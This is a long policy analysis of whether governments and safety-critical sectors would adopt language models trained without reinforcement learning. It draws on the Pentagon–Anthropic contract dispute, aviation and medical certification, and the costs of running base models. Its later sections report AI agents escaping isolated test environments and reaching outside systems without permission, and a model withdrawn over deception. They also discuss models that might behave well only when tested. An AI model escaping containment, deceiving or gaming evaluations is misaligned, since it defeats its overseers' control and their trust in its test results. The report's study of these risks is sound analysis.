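The department was afraid that a model would refuse to pursue its users' goals. Safety researchers who distrust reward training have a different fear, that a model will pursue goals its users never gave it. A plain predictor would lack trained refusals, but it would also follow instructions less dependably, so it is a poor solution to the department's problem. An RL-trained model with fewer restrictions is a much more obvious choice.

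### The dispute with Anthropic

The ruling arose from a disagreement over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" of Claude if the model was to join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued partly that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, given how grave a mistake would be.

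Hegseth's January strategy made the department's position a general rule by giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the department had many other vendors and would not let any vendor hold a veto. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, if it did not agree within three days. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a risk under two separate laws.

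The courts have since disagreed. In August the district court struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, reading the second law as covering risks from "any person", even without malice. It also found no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), but Morse thinks the court will probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

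The dispute is evidence against the simplest version of the premise that high-stakes users want the strongest model. Hegseth thought Claude was excellent but gave it up because he wanted control over its use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends putting control first on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a vendor of critical technology makes operations uncertain if it can decide which lawful uses to allow.

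But the government acted differently when it had no close substitute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it for cyber defence. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, part of the same department, began deploying it within weeks. NASA did too, and the White House budget office started writing rules to let other agencies follow. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of an article about his later interviews.

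These decisions suggest that officials will put control first when several models are almost equally good, but will look for a way around their own rules when one model can do something the others can't. A non-RL model would do badly in both cases. The department lost little general ability by replacing Claude with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, but it could have lost a year of progress by replacing Claude with a predictor. For officials to choose a predictor on its merits, it would need a distinctive strength, such as better forecasts or advice they had good reason to trust more.

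A more encouraging precedent from the dispute is Claude Gov, a separate family of models that Anthropic made for national-security customers. It had fewer restrictions than the public version and a monitoring system that could not interfere with the model's answers. Vendors will evidently maintain a special version for a large enough government customer, but no official has requested one without RL in any of the orders described here.

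### Rivalry and dependence

Hegseth calls military AI a race and says that "speed wins". He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. A supporter of non-RL models would probably reverse that judgement, since the main reason to accept a weaker model is that it may be easier to align.

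In a race, how a country's model compares with its rivals' matters more than its absolute ability, as it does for a bank whose attackers may have newer models. If one country uses its model to predict and disrupt another's supply convoys, the second country's old plans may no longer work, even though its model is as good as before. Both countries might be safer with weaker but better-understood models, but neither can easily check what the other is running, so each has a reason to upgrade first.

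This pressure is easiest to measure in cybersecurity. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company. In eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. A defender using an eighteen-month-old model may be preparing for much weaker attackers than it will face.

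Even a short lag can matter to these buyers. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which had reached a level of general ability that GPT-5.4 Pro passed only four months earlier. On 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, the most capable closed models gained full control of the program in about 20, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so customers would not normally get the same results. But an agency with special access might, which gives it a strong reason to prefer the newest model for this work.

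The case is weaker for much everyday defence. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A system administrator can use an older model or a checklist as a reminder to fix these.

Vendor lock-in also affects what governments buy, because replacing a model takes time once staff have built their prompts, tools and procedures around it. In March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, and Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all work with Anthropic. Removing one supplier's products therefore took half a year or more, despite orders from the president. During that period, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

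Lock-in would make a non-RL model harder to adopt if existing procedures rely on agents that use tools. Hegseth's strategy requires modular systems, whose parts the department can replace without the original contractor's help. If the department achieves this, it could also add a predictor as a second opinion without replacing anything. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* suggests that the legal side is still unclear, because the department's strategy for acquiring intellectual-property rights in military AI is conflicted. The department may be able to connect to a vendor's model but have no right to modify or keep it.

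### Britain and other allied governments

Outside the United States and China, governments have less choice over which model they use. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

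Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, recommend that Britain and similar countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on domestic hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve, and pool resources with neighbours. They don't advise these countries to train their own leading models. The cost of training one grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power involved. A government that followed this advice would use the strongest foreign models when it could, and keep a somewhat weaker one that nobody else could switch off.

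The need for a backup model is the most promising reason for a government to accept lag, because it depends on national security rather than on a view about RL. The backup could be non-RL, since several developers publish base weights and K2-V2 shows that a public university can build a reasoning model without an RL stage. But a ministry would probably choose an RL-trained open model such as Kimi K3, which can take over more of the work. British officials' tests also measure what models can do in an attack, not how developers trained them. Since these tests assess a threat and don't set purchasing rules, they offer little evidence of what a British ministry would buy for policy advice or forecasting.

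### Clearance, testing and human approval

Security checks make the 30-day target harder to meet. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that allowed it to support classified projects. It gained its main government approvals for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025, although some agencies had been using Claude since 2024. A model that reached agencies only after such a process could easily be two or three generations old.

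However, clearance applies to a company and cloud approvals apply to a service, so an established supplier doesn't have to start again with every model. The delay mainly affects newcomers. If OpenAI or Google offered a non-RL model through a service the department had already approved, the model could probably reach officials fairly quickly. A university or new public laboratory might have a better predictor and still wait a year or more for permission to supply it.

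The district court found it undisputed that the department and outside cloud companies evaluate every new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with people's answers. Developers can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so each upgrade is a new model and needs its own evaluation. If four vendors each released a model every two months, the department would need to evaluate 24 a year, or about one every fifteen days. Evaluators with too little time may prefer to keep a familiar model in service, which would help a slowly changing non-RL tier.

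Hegseth's strategy aims to remove this source of delay. It lists testing, certification and security authorisation among the possible "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 30-day target is an ambition, though, and the strategy doesn't specify what happens to a vendor that misses it.

Human approval could also reduce the advantage of agents. If an officer has to approve every strike, a faster model saves only the time before the officer's decision. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says people make the final decisions in that conflict. In Karnofsky's terms, the software is then a tool, however its developer trained it. But an officer who has a minute to judge a recommendation depends heavily on its quality, so approval rules may make the strongest model more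 attractive. A predictor would have an advantage only if it gave that officer fewer reasons to suspect its advice. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* raises the related concern that AI now filters the information commanders act on.

The agent incidents of 2026 might have made buyers more cautious. In July, OpenAI models in a test with reduced safeguards escaped an environment the company thought was isolated and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure of containment. They say that the models did what OpenAI had told them to do, that OpenAI had not enforced its limits, and that any organisation can learn to isolate its systems better. A buyer who agrees will ask for stronger barriers around the same models, while one who blames reward training itself, as Bengio and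 colleagues might, has more reason to ask for a different kind of model.

The Pentagon's stated objections have not moved in that direction. In the litigation, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested on whether it could trust Anthropic. On 20 November, four months after the Hugging Face incident, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker, which quotes him, he objected that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

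## Why safety-critical sectors keep older technology

The US military wants new models within 30 days of release, but other high-stakes sectors, such as aviation, nuclear power and railways, keep the same equipment for decades. They accept weaker performance because every change takes time and money and makes their safety record less relevant. An older, better-understood system can therefore survive beside a stronger one. This is a limited precedent for non-RL models, because leaving out RL isn't enough to make a language model well understood.

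### The cost of changing an approved system

Makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, the developer must meet 71 objectives. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test every condition in every decision. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground, the engine is idling and the pilot has pulled a lever. Engineers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

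If the developer later changes the program, engineers have to work out which requirements and tests the change affects, then repeat that work. A faster processor can also force them to repeat work, because it alters the timing of software tested on the old one. Spacecraft designers also use old chip designs because radiation can corrupt a chip's memory and hardening a chip against it takes years. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses a radiation-hardened version of the processor in Apple's first iMac, from 1998.

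A simplified calculation shows why an owner may turn down a better version:

net gain = v × (T − d) − A − q × L

Here v is the yearly benefit of the new version, T is the number of years until the next version replaces it, and d is the number of years approval takes. A is the cost of approval, q is the chance that the change introduces a serious fault, and L is the loss if that happens.

Suppose a new version would save $2 million a year, the next one is six years away, and approval takes a year and costs $3 million. Ignoring the risk of a fault, the owner gains $7 million over five years of use. But with a 1% chance of a fault that causes a $1 billion accident, the expected loss is $10 million, so the owner does better to keep the old version. Upgrading makes even less sense if a better version comes out every year, because each version is out of date by the time anyone can use it.

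An old system also has a service record. If it has run for n hours without failing, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n times an hour. At that confidence, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need about five weeks without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours. But aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which would take the same fleet about a thousand years to show. So for the most dangerous failures, authorities have to rely on how engineers designed and tested the system.

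Another advantage of old equipment is that engineers know how it fails. Railway interlockings stop signallers from setting conflicting routes, and many of them use electrical relays, which can fail in far fewer ways than software. If a relay loses power, gravity opens its contacts and the signals turn red.

In nuclear plants, a particular worry is a software fault shared by several backup channels. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared fault, both fail about once in 10,000. An old analogue channel can therefore be valuable partly because it works differently from a digital one.

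### When the old system becomes the hazard

*Information Technology*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, describes an extreme case of old equipment, the 8-inch floppy disks in the system that coordinates the operational functions of America's nuclear forces. The disks were part of an IBM computer first introduced in 1976. A Pentagon spokeswoman quoted by International Business Times said the system remained in use because "it still works". According to FedTech (2016), the Defense Department also argued that such old technology isolates the system from cyber threats. A modern computer with no outside connection would have much of the same protection. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019.

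Keeping old systems is also expensive. FedTech reports that the federal government spent more than 75% of its 2015 IT budget on operations and maintenance. As those costs rose, annual spending on development and modernisation fell by $7.3 billion between 2010 and 2017.

In air traffic control, old technology has itself become a danger. An outage in an ageing system shut down American airspace in 2023, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reviewed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports that the FAA judged 51 unsustainable, for reasons including outdated functions and a lack of spare parts. Some replacements were still 10 to 13 years away. In December 2024, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that another 54 systems were potentially unsustainable, so the FAA had doubts about three-quarters of the total. The FAA estimates that repairs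 will cost $8 billion, according to TechSpot, which also reports that someone caused the 2023 outage by accidentally deleting critical files, so age was probably not the only problem.

Replacing an old system is also risky. GAO examined federal efforts to acquire 16 critical IT systems, mostly to replace or modernise old ones, and found many at high risk of security threats, technical problems or overspending. But in the calculation above, decay raises v because each extra year with the old system brings another chance of failure. An owner who waits until that risk is obvious may still need a decade to replace the system.

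A language model's weights don't wear out, but the chips and software that run them become obsolete, and the model's information goes out of date. A railway interlocking can apply the same rules for forty years, but a forecasting model whose training text ends in 2026 has to be given later facts, such as who governs France in 2030.

### Locked medical devices and planned changes

Medical regulators have looked for a way to let manufacturers update approved AI without repeating the approval process each time. In December 2024 Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. A manufacturer could release a new version, but a significant change generally required a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's target for 510(k), its most common route to market, is 90 days of its own review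 time. Waiting for a decision on each update would be impractical for a manufacturer that wanted to update its software every month.

The FDA first proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in a 2019 discussion paper, but did not issue final guidance until December 2024 (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer sets out in advance what it intends to change and how it will test each change, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, though some changes outside the plan still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

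These plans make upgrades cheaper and faster, which weakens one of the main reasons to keep an older model. They probably help most with modest updates. The maker of a program that analyzes X-rays can describe in advance how it will retrain the program on images from more hospitals, but would find it much harder to describe the effects of switching to a new general-purpose language model.

### What regulators have said about language models

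Regulators of medicines manufacturing have come closest to refusing language models outright. In July 2025 European officials and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft of Annex 22, on AI, for the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they don't learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". PharmTech (2026) notes that manufacturers could still use them for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking it.

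This exclusion may not last. Some commenters on the draft wanted it to allow some use of language models, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, and the European Medicines Agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 while it reassessed the question. Scilife, a software vendor, says the workshop did not change the draft.

The draft excludes both predictors and RL-trained language models, and its reasoning doesn't favour predictors. A developer can make either kind give the same answer to the same prompt by freezing its weights, always taking the most probable next token, and using hardware and software that do the arithmetic identically each time. A base model might be a little easier to test because it can give a forecast directly as the probability of the word "yes", without first writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, though an RL-trained model can also answer briefly.

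Aviation regulators are trying to develop a way to approve machine learning systems, but their usual methods suit these systems poorly. A neural network does nearly the same multiplications for every input, so a few tests could run every line of its code and show almost nothing about how it behaves. FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning last updated in 2024, states that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Developers describe the behaviour of ordinary software fully through requirements, but in a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that they may struggle to do this for a trained system. It also says that AI cannot lower safety expectations, so developers need other evidence.

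EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft concept paper (EASA, 2026) that extends its technical guidance to RL and to operations with no person present. Its guidance had not previously addressed RL, so a system trained without rewards had a somewhat clearer path to approval. EASA probably had control systems in mind more than chatbots, but the change suggests that regulators would rather learn to assess RL than exclude it.

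The same draft covers language models, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog about the draft's opening chapters. Developers could use off-the-shelf models if they carefully evaluated the models' performance and kept within strict limits on how critical the function is. EASA doesn't think anyone can currently certify artificial general intelligence. The draft isn't binding, and a joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. That standard is planned for publication by the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from June.

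American aviation officials have been less specific about language models. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) doesn't mention them, but it calls for automated systems whose behaviour is predictable and unambiguous to the pilot. The FAA has started an AI project to ease the workload of air traffic controllers. One participant told Ogozalek and Pawlyk that the project isn't focused on "safety critical functions" (*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, 2026).

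These positions leave more room for systems that advise people than for systems that act on their own. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that it does if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check. One system shown at EASA's September 2026 event was designed to help pilots compare options in the cockpit, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. A predictor could do this kind of work, but so could an RL-trained model, and a pilot can't verify a forecast before acting on it.

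### Where the analogy with predictors breaks down

Relay interlockings and old avionics stay in service because engineers specified what they should do, tested them against that specification and then left them unchanged. Their age alone would not justify trusting them. A base model has no specification beyond predicting text, and small changes in wording can change its performance a great deal, which a regulator would count as a defect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, forcing a single word into a base model's answers raised or lowered its mathematics scores.

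Developers can freeze and test an RL-trained model too. It might even be easier to approve, because post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and keep to a format, though supervised fine-tuning can teach much of this without rewards. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes how Collins Aerospace took a small machine-learning program for calculating the best cruising altitude to the FAA. The speaker who described the program said that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique they used to build it. If regulators accept that approach, leaving out RL won't by itself help a developer get approval.

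Better performance may also make approval easier. mefby reports that EASA's draft would let a system meet an assurance level one step lower if it clearly made operations safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. The strongest model would be the most likely to qualify for that reduction. A weaker predictor would need a much smaller risk of serious failure to make up for its lower performance.

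Many proposed uses of predictors also have no certifying authority. A ministry that wants a second opinion on a treaty can change models without asking an aviation or medical regulator. It may run its own tests, as the Pentagon does with each new version of Claude, but these usually cost far less than certifying flight software. Old equipment stays in aircraft because replacements are expensive and slow to approve, so the same reasoning favours frequent upgrades where approval is cheap and quick.

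### What a predictor would need

A developer that wanted these advantages for a predictor would have to start with a narrow task that people can test, such as estimating the chance that a particular ceasefire lasts six months. Advising a foreign minister would be much too broad. The developer would then have to freeze the weights, the prompt template, the sources the model receives and the method for reading its answer. Changing any of these could change the forecasts, so the developer would have to test the whole system again after each change.

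Aviation certifiers also need to know a system's operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it should work. Even in aviation, developers lack guidance on how to define this domain, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which proposes setting out the conditions in tables. For a camera that looks for runways, a table might give ranges for altitude, light and weather. It's much less obvious what the columns should be for political questions, or how anyone would notice that a new crisis fell outside the tested range.

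Slow change could help the predictor build the record of forecasts it would need. Testing a model on past events is risky because its training data may include the outcomes, so a customer has to wait a year to score its one-year forecasts fairly. If a reliable model gives each of 100 independent events a 90% chance, about 90 should happen, with a standard error of 3. That sample is large enough to expose a model whose "90%" events happen only 75% of the time, but too small to detect one whose events happen 87% of the time. If the developer releases a new version every two months, each one will be replaced before its one-year forecasts can be scored.

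A customer who insisted on a track record would accept a model at least a year old, so lag would be much less of an objection. But an RL-trained model of the same age could have an equally long record, and it might have forecast better. A predictor could build up a record safely by running alongside existing advisers, with nobody acting on its answers. EASA's draft, as mefby describes it, allows such "shadow operations" for aviation systems.

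A predictor's most valuable advantage would be evidence that its test results are more trustworthy. Certification depends on a system behaving in service as it did in testing, and engineers have little reason to doubt that conventional software will. People who fear that reward training gives models goals of their own might also fear that a capable RL-trained model could recognise a test and behave well only there. If researchers could show that predictors don't do this, a regulator would have a reason to prefer a predictor that performed equally well. This can't be assumed, because text in tests differs from text elsewhere, so a base model may also answer differently when a prompt looks like a test.

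A predictor trained without RL might also be useful as a second channel alongside an RL-trained model, as analogue equipment can be in a nuclear plant. It could be less accurate than the RL-trained model and still help if it made different mistakes. But two models built from the same base learned from the same text, so they may share many errors about the world. Before paying for both, a buyer should measure how often they are wrong on the same questions.

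## Whether a developer would keep offering a non-RL model

A buyer who wanted a predictor as a second opinion would still need someone to supply it. A developer could publish a base model's weights once, which costs very little. It could also run a base model as a paid service for a few million dollars a year, which a large developer could easily afford, or train and update a separate non-RL tier, which could cost tens of millions of dollars per generation. Several open-weight developers still publish their base models, but OpenAI has closed its base-model service, apparently because it expected to get more from using the same chips and engineers elsewhere.

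### What each commitment costs

The weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so uploading them is cheap. Hosting companies can then decide whether to sell access. The main drawback for the developer is that it can't recall the weights if a rival builds on them or someone misuses them.

To run a model, a developer needs enough chips to hold it in memory. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of MAI-Base-1 or Kimi K2 fills at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. A group of 64 could hold four copies. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill 35 chips before anyone typed a word, so 64 would hold only one copy. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the yearly bill is:

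64 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.7 million

Actual GPU rental prices depend heavily on the contract and the seller. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives the price of one-year contracts. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks prices posted by 75 providers, and *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists the largest cloud companies' prices.

| H100 rental | Price per chip-hour | 64 chips for a year |
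|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $1.3 million |
| Median reserved price, November 2026 (Sarı) | $3.26 | $1.8 million |
| Median on-demand price, November 2026 (Sarı) | $3.92 | $2.2 million |
| Amazon on-demand, September 2026 (Laurent) | $6.88 | $3.9 million |
| Google Cloud on-demand, September 2026 (Laurent) | $11.06 | $6.2 million |

The assumed $3 is therefore reasonable for a customer who commits in advance. Large mixture-of-experts models run best on newer systems that link 72 chips in one rack, according to SemiAnalysis. Those chips are more expensive, and 64 B300s at Sarı's median reserved price of $5.02 an hour would cost $2.8 million a year. But each B300 is faster and has more memory than an H100, so a small service might need fewer chips.

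Staff could easily cost more than the chips. Five engineers at $400,000 each would add $2 million. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow "roughly linearly" with their number, so an extra model isn't close to free even for a company that already runs several.

A research service could be much smaller. One copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model, running on 16 H100s for 40 hours a week, would use about $130,000 worth of chip time a year at the median on-demand price. It would be slow when many people used it at once, and unavailable to customers outside those hours.

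A non-RL tier need not cost much to train if the developer takes each new base from its RL pipeline and adds a short stage of SFT. A separate pretraining run, perhaps to keep out AI-written text or to favour news over code, would cost more. MAI-Base-1's pretraining took about 4.2 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200, a chip of similar speed to those Microsoft used, at $3.68 an hour, while Sarı's on-demand median is $7.99. At those prices, a comparable run would cost between $15 million and $34 million. The developer would have to pay this again for each generation, and would probably want trial runs as well.

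### Demand and competing uses for the chips

OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for davinci-002, its last public base model. At that price, a service would have to sell 840 billion tokens a year to cover $1.7 million of chip rental, or 84 million forecasts if each takes 10,000 tokens. Subscriptions look more realistic, since a thousand institutions each paying $140 a month would bring in the same amount.

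These sums are small for a leading developer, so if one declines to run a base model, cost isn't the reason. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was running at more than $25 billion a year, or about $1.7 million every 35 minutes.

But the developer also gives up whatever else the chips could earn. Suppose each chip-hour costs $3 and would bring in $9 from customers of the flagship model. Moving 64 chips to a base model would then lose the developer about $5 million of flagship revenue a year. A base-model service that earned $2 million a year would cover the cost of the chips but still leave the company $3 million worse off than if it had used them for the flagship. This loss arises only when customers want more of the flagship than the company can supply.

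That was the situation for much of 2026. One-year H100 contracts cost almost 40% more in March than in October 2025. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Conditions were still tight in November, when Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These are percentages of advertisements, not chips, and some providers don't state their stock.

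### The retirement of OpenAI's base models

OpenAI has sold access to base models for longer than most developers, and its record is the best evidence of how a commercial developer treats them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives most of the dates below, and Microsoft gives those for Azure, its cloud service.

| Base model | Access ended | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci (GPT-3) | 4 January 2024 | babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
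| code-davinci-002 | 4 January 2024 (first announced for 23 March 2023) | An instruction-following GPT-3.5 |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 on Azure | 27 January 2025 | None listed |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 at OpenAI | 28 September 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini |

OpenAI originally gave users of code-davinci-002 three days' notice that it would withdraw the model. It then let approved researchers keep using it, and later gave some outside researchers access to GPT-4's base model, which it never sold to the public. Such arrangements cost little and limit misuse, but they depend on the company's goodwill, so a ministry could hardly rely on them in its planning.

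By November 2026, every replacement OpenAI suggested for a retiring general-purpose text model belonged to the GPT-6 family, and none was a base model. However, the company says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A government or bank willing to pay for its own chips might therefore keep a model that the public can no longer use, provided OpenAI once offered it.

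In its 2023 announcement *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI said it had no plans to release new models publicly through its older text-completion interface. Its newer chat interface already accounted for 97% of GPT use through the API, the service that lets other companies' software call a model. The base models shared the remaining 3% with older instruction-following models. OpenAI wanted to use its computing capacity better, and had found that the chat interface's structured prompts often gave better results. These prompts also separate a user's text from the developer's instructions. This lowers the risk of prompt injection, where a model follows instructions in hostile text.

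OpenAI cited declining use when it announced in September 2025 that it would retire davinci-002. This is weak evidence about demand for a modern base model. On its *davinci-002* product page, OpenAI rated the model's intelligence "Low" and told most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The model's knowledge stopped in September 2021, five years before it closed, and customers had been unable to start new fine-tuning on it since October 2024. Few people would choose a chat model with those limitations either. A base checkpoint from the GPT-6 family might attract far more users, but OpenAI has never tested this.

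Misuse and copying don't appear among OpenAI's stated reasons, but both probably matter more for a current base model than they did for davinci-002. A base model has no trained refusals, so the developer must rely on filters around it. Copying is a risk because the base model is the most expensive part for a newcomer to reproduce. Cursor, for example, avoided that expense by starting from Kimi K2.5. A paid service keeps the weights private, but if it returns the probability of every possible next token, a rival can use them for distillation and learn more than it would from the generated text alone. A developer could reduce this leak by returning probabilities only for a short list of allowed answers.

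### GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 3

GPT-4.5 was trained with RL, but it is a relevant example of a newer model with devoted users and high running costs. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported at the model's launch in February 2025 that it was very expensive to run and that OpenAI was unsure about offering it through the API in the long term. In April, OpenAI announced that API access would end on 14 July.

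ITdaily's *OpenAI wants to remove largest AI model GPT-4.5 from API* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks "at much lower cost and latency". Customers in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), thought GPT-4.5 understood complicated requests better than its replacement, and several asked the company to raise the price instead of removing the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT but still closed API access.

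People who post in such a thread are not typical customers, and nobody knows how many would have paid double. But the decision suggests that if a cheaper model does well enough on benchmarks, a developer may withdraw one that some customers consider the best available. A predictor's main strengths, such as well-judged probabilities or a wide range of voices, are also hard to see in the usual benchmarks.

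Anthropic made the opposite decision about Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), the company formally retired the model in January 2026, 22 months after its release, but kept it available to all paying users of its website and to API customers who apply. It chose Opus 3 because many users loved its character and researchers found it interesting. Because Anthropic is unsure whether its models have moral status, it also wanted to act on preferences Opus 3 had expressed in a "retirement interview".

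None of these reasons depends on Opus 3 being close to the frontier. Anthropic's decision to keep running it is the best precedent for a non-RL tier at a commercial laboratory, because it shows that a developer will sometimes pay to run an outdated model that it values for something else. But Opus 3 had years of loyal users before it was retired, while almost nobody outside the laboratories has used the base model of a current flagship. Anthropic also hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

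Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it publicly releases or uses heavily in-house for as long as the company exists. It calls this a low-cost step. The promise may not cover a base checkpoint that Anthropic never released and used only as the starting point for RL.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI had an unusually good reason to consider a non-RL model in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. In August it announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. Anthropic also suspended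 some of its RL training that summer.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission and ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that during the pause its engineers built offline training environments and had teams of OpenAI's own agents try to escape from them. OpenAI made these changes in response to containment failures and did not change its training method.

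Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within its users' limits, and that testers found problems with deception. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one day after the cancellation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*.

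Sol is a smaller agent of the same general kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* promotes it for coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale. In a stress test of safety during computer use, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the previous Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI thus treated bad behaviour as something to measure and reduce within its usual method. By 22 November, the menu beside its help page *Working with evals* linked to a guide for GPT-6.2.

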